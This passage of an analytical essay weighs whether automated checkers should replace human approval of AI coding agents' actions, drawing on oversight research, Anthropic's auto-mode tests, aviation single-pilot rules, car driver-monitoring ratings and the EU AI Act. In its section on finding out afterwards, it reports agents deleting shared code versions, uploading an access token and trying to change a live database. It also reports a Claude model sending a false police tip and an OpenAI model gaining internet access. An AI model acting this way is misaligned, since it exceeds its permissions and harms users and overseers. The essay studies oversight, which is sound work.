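| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

People stopped 143 commands (13.6%), while the checker stopped 937 (89%). People were also not much use as a backup, stopping only six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, but it would have meant interrupting everybody all day.

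People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated: about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits the laboratory experiments on complacency, where monitoring deteriorated within about 20 minutes. However, Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, so some of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

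The testers were not risking their own projects, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The artificial setting might explain part of the sixfold gap between people and the checker, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will involve riskier work and more serious accidents, even if users supervise them carefully.

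### A better check or a bad prompt?

Anthropic says it replaced a weak human check with a stronger automated one. The test supports this, but only in comparison with the prompt Claude Code had been using. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic gave people a poor interface, showed that they used it badly, and treated the result as a reason to remove them. Billings would have blamed the design before the operator, because the old prompts interrupted programmers dozens or hundreds of times a day and usually showed a command without its consequences.

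Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that they think about plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one, because they can also reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

Anthropic did not test auto mode against a better-designed human review. The closest comparison is a small experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). It used requests that look harmless unless the user knows what happened earlier. For example, sending a file to an approved accountant seems fine until the user learns that the file contains records the accountant was not supposed to get. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions.

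| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

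Better approval screens cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the test were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary work nearly every request is safe, and nobody has shown that the benefit would last through a thousand safe requests.

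The best screen also took twice as long to use as the simplest. At 100 prompts a day, a programmer would spend 55 minutes approving actions instead of 27. Few people would accept that, so a good screen is practical only with far fewer prompts.

The modelling study *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that asking users for approval less often can also be safer. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and asks about all of them. The user might stop 5% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session. If a filter instead picks five actions to ask about, those five include 60% of the dangerous ones, and the user stops 17% of those, then about 10% of all dangerous actions are stopped. Both rates are low, but the user stops about twice as many dangerous actions when asked about five actions instead of 500.

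In Yan's experiment, asking people to approve fewer actions did not make them more careful. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. In another group, a model handled eight routine actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. That group allowed 46% of the seven. However, 18 actions may have been too few to tire anyone, and some of the extra actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

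A third group wrote rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly kept the decision for themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overstepped. This group blocked only 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually.

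A fair test of Anthropic's decision would therefore compare the old prompts and auto mode with a third option, in which the checker handles routine actions and sends a few doubtful ones to the user with a clear statement of the consequences. Only such a test could show whether this option works better than auto mode alone.

### Who gains from fewer interruptions?

Anthropic, which sells the Claude agent, benefits if customers can leave it running. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because heavy users may have been quicker to adopt it. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality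 of the code, and somebody has to review the extra ones.

The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic chose, differ in how closely they supervise agents. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four agents at once and has left one working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., but he goes back to approving actions himself when Claude comments on other people's code. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each action by hand when the agent can change live systems, because he remains responsible for the result. Both engineers set the level of automation for each job, so a default affects them less than it affects people who never change it.

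Other developers offer similar choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could not see into or control well. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode and a mode that gives the agent full access.

### What experienced users do

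People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions without supervising it less. In a February 2026 Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from what Billings called management by consent to management by exception, watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong.

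*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt agents. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The rise in interruptions is therefore less reassuring than it would be if people were mainly stepping in to prevent harm. Interruptions per action may not have risen either, because an agent that no longer stops for approval can do more in each turn.

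Wu and colleagues also found that developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, about half of the total, were almost as likely as others to approve its actions without looking closely. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of a security problem with agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also did so more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

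These answers come from volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the pattern matches Skitka's experiments, in which students followed a faulty aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

### A million lines in 11 days

Programmers who don't check each command an agent runs can still check the finished code, if there isn't too much of it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the widely used programming tool Bun, had Claude translate it into another programming language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 a day, and the new version came to about a million lines.

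SmartBear, which makes code-review tools, studied reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised programmers to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, a day's share of the original code would take 97 hours to read. The million new lines would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

Sumner did not try to read it all. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each kind of code, and tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every piece of new code, instructed to assume it was wrong. Then the agents kept fixing the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two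 minutes into the full run, some agents began undoing one another's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 older ones. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but anyone can inspect the code.

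By Billings's standards, Sumner was in command of the project and informed about its progress, though not about most of the lines of code. This worked because Bun already had thorough tests that did not depend on the programming language, and few other jobs have an equivalent. Sumner's experience of writing the first version himself also helped. Someone who learns to program by supervising agents will not have that experience, which is the problem Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of plant supervisors.

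### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents makes it harder for people to oversee them. A person who uses an agent has to get the work done and also guard against the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also reports this shortcut, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The person also gets less practice at the underlying task, and so becomes worse at spotting mistakes.

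Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often train their models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will make models produce more output like that, and the next users will have even less reason to look closely.

There is good evidence that people take shortcuts and get tired, but less evidence that they lose skills permanently or for long periods, and much of that comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. When Anthropic's testers became less careful after 50 prompts, they were probably tired or bored, which a break might fix. The effect on training is a reasonable concern, but nobody has yet measured it in practice.

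Mitchell and colleagues propose steps for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. Developers could have users write down their own view before they see the agent's, and let them review related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also have work approved by someone who doesn't gain from approving it, and drop output targets that penalize careful checking.

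Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's test was a one-off version of this. A company that ran such a test every month would know how well its reviewers catch errors, which hardly any company knows now. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that managers could use the results against staff.

Some of these measures cost little, but dropping output targets is difficult for a firm whose rivals keep theirs. Redesigning the screen is easier but has limits. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter made the job more interesting, and a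 way to share examples with colleagues made it less lonely. Neither eased the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered, because the lecturer used their feedback to change the assistant only once.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for users to form stable habits. Others think that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that no screen can relieve a reviewer's exhaustion or give them expertise. Hossain's results support both sides, since better information reduced unsafe approvals, but people with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

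The last objection is that well-designed AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that failures are unavoidable in systems meant to serve people with conflicting needs. That is convincing against the claim that people will soon have nothing to do, but less convincing against Anthropic's narrower claim that a machine already judges single commands better than a distracted person does, which could be true even if the machine makes mistakes. If the narrower claim is true, companies should direct people's limited attention to plans, unusual cases and final results.

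### Finding out afterwards

People who no longer approve each action need to find out quickly when something goes wrong. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which agents overstepped inside the company. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server. In another it uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to change a live database. Each time the agent was trying to help but took initiative the user had not intended.

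In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, and Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Few organisations know more about Claude than Anthropic does, so an ordinary company could easily take as long to notice something similar.

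Logs would help, but only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. Accident reports also suggest that supervision often fails before the damage happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect of the action clear (some reports involved both). The unclear prompts show that asking for approval doesn't help much if people can't understand what they are approving. The reports can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with it went well.

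### Is competition removing the human?

Agent developers have a commercial reason to interrupt users less than their rivals do. In Wu's survey, 91% of respondents used at least two agents and 74% used at least three, so a programmer who gets tired of one agent's questions can easily turn to another. In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic also compared itself with OpenAI. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model in Codex's automated review mode. Both companies can advertise results like these, but they gain little by advertising how well their customers supervise agents.

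But users were getting rid of the prompts before Anthropic did. The engineer at Nuro had begun building his own automatic checker before auto mode came out, and Gusto adopted auto mode partly because engineers were bypassing the checks altogether. A company with no rivals would have heard the same complaints. The simpler explanation, that people dislike interruptions, therefore fits the evidence at least as well as the claim that competition makes firms remove human control.

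Companies that buy agents, by contrast, may be moving towards more human control. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

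Corporate policy rarely changes that much in a month. The surveys had different, self-selected respondents, so some of the drop may reflect who answered. But the share fell even further among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. Buyers had reason to be cautious. In August, 61% of those whose organisations test AI systems before release said that at least one had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

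The share of respondents who named human review as the reliability expense that would grow most over the next year barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. Meanwhile, agents are producing more code, and 69% of the developers in Wu's survey said line-by-line review could not keep up. If a company keeps its human approver but doesn't pay for more reviewing time, that person will have less time for each change.

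## Can rules, ratings or agreements give firms time?

A firm that wants to test its automation for longer may lose customers to a rival that launches now. A regulator can remove that risk by holding every firm to the same standard before launch. Less drastic measures include ratings that testers publish to help careful firms win customers, laws that require human oversight, and promises by firms to hold back.

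### Europe keeps two pilots at the controls

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that long-haul flights would need fewer pilots. They argued that cockpits were already highly automated, and that further systems, procedures and training could make such flights as safe as today's.

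For a study commissioned by EASA, a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre listed 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot was asleep (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The group used earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The proposal had to be as safe as flying with two pilots, so a low risk was not enough.

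A second pilot also watches the first. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and the researchers found no equipment that could match this speed. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem later, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. In one of the new experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot can't take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

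In the other experiment, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. One pilot left the cockpit, and the other had to deal with a sick passenger on one flight and two hydraulic failures on another. To represent recovery from sleep, the rules barred the returning pilot from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes. Five of the nine returning pilots broke this rule on the first flight and six on the second. One pilot, while alone, chose to divert to a closed airport and realised the mistake only when explaining the plan to the returning colleague.

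Almost all the pilots said they might hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a very good reason. Some feared that airlines would plan longer flights around the rest periods, so waking the other pilot could mean failing to reach the destination within legal working hours. A procedure that lets a pilot call for help whenever necessary may therefore work less well under production pressure.

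Nine crews are too few to show how often such problems would happen. Nobody in the A350 experiment slept, which probably made the task easier. Some results were favourable. In the first experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted solo period, although the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that safety equal to that of two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. This does not prove that having a lone pilot at the controls is more dangerous, because manufacturers had not given the researchers the details they needed to judge several systems meant to support that pilot. The missing details counted against the manufacturers because they had to show that safety would be equal. Boeing, by contrast, won approval for the 737 MAX while withholding important facts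 about its software.

Accident records support keeping a second pilot, though they are old. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US figures from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those aircraft were far less automated than a modern airliner, so the figures can't show how dangerous it would be today for one pilot to fly the cruise alone.

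Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect as well as relevant expertise, opposed the proposal. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Other cases give this some support, but American unions gave a similar warning about removing flight engineers, and accident rates did not rise. Medical experts also raised concerns. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators count on the second pilot when they assess the risk of a pilot falling ill, so they would need a new way to assess it.

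Both sides were represented in the study's consultation group, which included pilots, airlines, Airbus, Embraer and Dassault, but the public heard less about the study. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, reports that EASA kept the researchers away from public events because the subject was so sensitive, and asked them to stop promoting their own website so that EASA's page would be the only official source of updates. The results are now public, but a more open debate might have put pressure on manufacturers to explain their systems.

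FLYER, an aviation magazine, reports that the ECA believes single-pilot flight has stalled for now. EASA would reconsider if manufacturers developed a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and deals with security threats. They would first have to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because passengers would get the safer technology immediately and only the savings from using fewer pilots would be delayed.

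The rule applies to all airlines operating under European rules, so none of them can undercut another by leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. That also removes much of the reason for Airbus to rush a single-pilot cockpit to market before Boeing. The rule protects human control directly, but only by setting the number of pilots, and two pilots can still be confused by the same display.

### What car ratings reward

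A car buyer can't easily tell how well a driver-assistance system keeps people attentive. In March 2024 the US insurers' research group IIHS published grades for 14 such systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). It rated one acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good.

In the tests for IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, testers covered the driver-monitoring camera, hid the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. With hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. A good system should warn an inattentive driver in two ways, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds, and start slowing the car within 35 seconds if the driver doesn't respond. The grades for four well-known systems show how uneven the safeguards were.

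| System | Overall | Watching the driver | Reminders | Emergency response | Keeping safety features on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

GM's driver-facing camera was a better safeguard than a sensor in the steering wheel, but these tests suggest it was still easy to fool. Ford's BlueCruise did better at watching the driver, but people still died in crashes involving it. The tests measure how the car responds to an inattentive driver, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that drivers will pay attention.

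IIHS also checked whether the car keeps the driver involved. For example, lane-centring should not switch off whenever the driver steers a little, because that discourages people from steering at all. The ratings are therefore unusually close to Billings's idea of human-centred automation. Crash-test ratings, by contrast, do not measure whether the driver is in control.

IIHS expected rapid improvement, because in each category at least one system did well and some faults could be fixed with just a software update. Tesla changed its warnings in the December 2023 recall, which came after the version IIHS tested, and IIHS said other manufacturers were making changes too. But in January 2026 IIHS's published list still contained only the original 14 systems, so buyers could not tell from the ratings whether systems had improved.

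The safeguard grades also don't count towards IIHS's Top Safety Pick awards, which carmakers use in advertising. The 2026 award rules do include a harder test of automatic braking. More than 70% of the 2025 models that IIHS tested did well enough on it, as did more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by March. The rating may have helped, but a US government rule requiring better automatic braking also gave carmakers a reason to improve. Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award* reports that IIHS plans to add driver monitoring to the award criteria.

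Europe's main car-safety programme, Euro NCAP, has already done something similar. It used to grade assisted driving separately from its five-star rating, so the Atto 3, from the Chinese carmaker BYD, had five stars even though Euro NCAP graded its driver assistance "Not Recommended", as Auto Express reported. BYD told Euro NCAP that its newer models had more advanced systems, but it was unclear whether those would do better.

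Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports that four cars received the top grade for assisted driving in June 2025. Tesla's Model S and Volvo's EX30 received only a "Moderate" grade. Carscoops reports that the Tesla scored 30% for assistance competence, which includes how well the system communicates with the driver, while Kia's much cheaper EV3 scored 74%. Good driver support therefore doesn't have to make a car expensive.

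The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, reports in *Euro NCAP* that since 2026 a car has needed to track the driver's eyes and head continuously to earn five stars. Cars also earn credit for responding when a driver is unconscious. Smart Eye, which sells driver-monitoring systems and so benefits from the change, says monitoring is now worth up to 25 points, compared with two before.

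Many buyers don't want a car that nags them, so a good separate grade for driver monitoring may not increase sales. But they do want five stars, because the overall rating also covers how well the car protects people in a crash. A carmaker that wants to advertise five stars now has to install the monitoring as well. Euro NCAP reviews its criteria every three years, which gives manufacturers time to prepare, but software can change several times between reviews.

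Ratings can help a careful firm recover some of its costs, but they don't stop a manufacturer from launching early, and a poor grade may arrive after thousands of people have bought the car. Ratings help least where rushing wins many customers from rivals, because the extra sales from a good grade may not make up for the customers a careful firm loses by waiting.

### A legal duty to keep people in control

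Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and some police work. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its results, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

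This closely resembles Billings's requirements for command, information and monitoring. Lawmakers originally planned to apply these duties from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late. It also presented the changes as a way to make European firms more competitive, which suggests that governments, like companies, can worry about falling behind.

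A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its supplier significantly changes its design, though public authorities have until 2030 to comply. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the duties begin, so a rule meant to slow firms down until people can supervise their products could speed them up for a time.

A more fundamental objection is that people usually can't do what oversight policies expect of them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. If Green is right, requiring oversight doesn't help, and it can make a bad system seem acceptable because officials can say that a person has the final decision. That person then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require a government agency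 to justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of this concern. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Staff could change its decisions, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to people on benefits, but many did not do so properly, partly because their targets were based on the number of notices they issued.

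The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person must have a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. A supplier can provide a stop button and a clear screen, but the employer decides whether staff have enough time and whether they risk their careers by using the button.

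A supervisor's intentions may be the hardest condition to meet, because a supervisor who shares the company's aims won't necessarily protect anyone else. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI system and others with advice from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

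The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of the people as well as the software. Auditors could check how often reviewers accept the machine's advice, but frequent agreement may only mean that the machine is usually right. Airport security uses a better method. Software adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans and tells screeners whether they spotted them, which measures whether people catch errors and keeps them alert. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands worked in much the same way.

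Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and suppliers to manage the systems' risks, which partly answers Green. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch, and for most high-risk uses suppliers assess their own systems. An authority can later impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales; for a large company, the higher figure applies. Suppliers that care mainly about cost could still meet the oversight duty with a screen that nobody has time to read. The act would give much stronger protection if regulators asked for test results like the airports'.

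Much of the automation now spreading at work also falls outside the duty. A coding agent, for example, is generally not high-risk under the act, even if it could delete a company's database by mistake.

### What AI developers have promised

The leading AI developers have written policies that describe the safeguards a powerful model needs before they release it. Some of these policies let a company change its requirements in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might do so if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had a similar provision. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise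 to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors might go ahead anyway.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. When two firms compete for years, each can discourage the other from rushing by threatening to rush too. A firm that promises to take care whatever happens gives up that threat, so its rival can win customers by rushing.

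But the threat discourages a rival only if both firms can see what the other is doing, and outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a developer has tested a model. A company that wants to release its own model also decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough. Two firms that both meant to be careful could each wrongly conclude that the other had moved first. The clause would then weaken the promise when competition is strongest.

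Developers sometimes pause work on their own. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

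The pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work without waiting for its rivals. But it lasted only 11 days and followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore. It is much weaker evidence that a company would delay a finished product for six months because customers found it hard to supervise. Most of what the public knows about the episode also comes from OpenAI itself.

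A joint commitment could reduce what each firm loses by holding back. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

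The accord covers several direct rivals, which is an advantage over a promise by one company. But it doesn't cover Chinese developers, whose best models are only months behind, and hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to delay anything. The accord's value will depend on whether auditors can see test results that a company would rather hide, and on what happens if they find a problem.

These measures mostly concern safety in general, especially the danger that a model will help someone commit a serious attack or escape its developer's control. OpenAI's halt system gives OpenAI's own staff control of a machine, but it gives no extra time or information to a programmer at another company who has to approve 100 actions a day. The accord's standards could require developers to test whether customers can supervise their agents, but nothing announced so far commits developers to such tests.

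### How much time do they give, and at what cost?

| Measure | Which rivals it covers | Who checks | Can it delay a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe's two-pilot rule | All airlines under European rules | The regulator, in advance | Yes, until the evidence is good enough |
| Car safety ratings | Makers of the models tested | Independent testers, often after sales begin | No |
| Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU | Mostly the suppliers, with later enforcement | Yes, if the supplier isn't ready to comply |
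| AI developers' promises | Only the firms that make them | The firms, and soon auditors for some | Yes, if the firm chooses to wait |

Only the two-pilot rule reliably gives firms time, because it covers the rivals in its market and someone independent checks the evidence first. It is also the hardest to copy, because EASA already had the power to approve aircraft and flight procedures, and the industry has a few large manufacturers that change their designs slowly. A regulator that tested every AI agent update this way would need far more staff or would delay many harmless changes.

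Delay can also lead to deaths. By Teoh and colleagues' calculations, Waymo's driverless cars had about 2.8 fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers. If that difference held on the roads in question, a rule that made people drive 100 million miles instead of such cars would lead to roughly 280 more crashes. The head of IIHS, David Harkey, told WTOP News in *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that it could take several more years to collect enough data to judge such cars. If regulators had kept the cars off the road to wait for that data, much of it would not exist, and people would have been hurt in crashes that the cars could have avoided.

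Delay does less harm where the benefit is mostly convenience. IIHS said in 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation made driving safer. In the 2026 interview, Harkey said it could have a safety benefit, but he still worried about distraction. If a carmaker had to delay hands-free steering for a year to improve its driver monitoring, people would keep steering for themselves, and automatic braking would still be available. They would lose some comfort and perhaps a small safety benefit.

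The main benefit of letting one pilot fly alone would be lower costs for airlines. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings, because they assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. If regulators relaxed those limits, airlines could send two pilots on flights that now need three, so the rule against flying alone may cost them more than the study suggests.

Regulators can reduce what firms lose by waiting if they treat installing a useful machine and removing the person who supervises it as separate decisions. An airline can install a system that detects a drowsy pilot and still keep two pilots. This works less well for a robotaxi, where keeping a driver removes most of the saving and leaves someone with the monotonous job of watching. A regulator could instead limit the number of robotaxis or the streets they use, and relax the limits as the evidence improves. A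 firm would still gain something by deploying early, but it would have to produce good safety data before it could gain much more.
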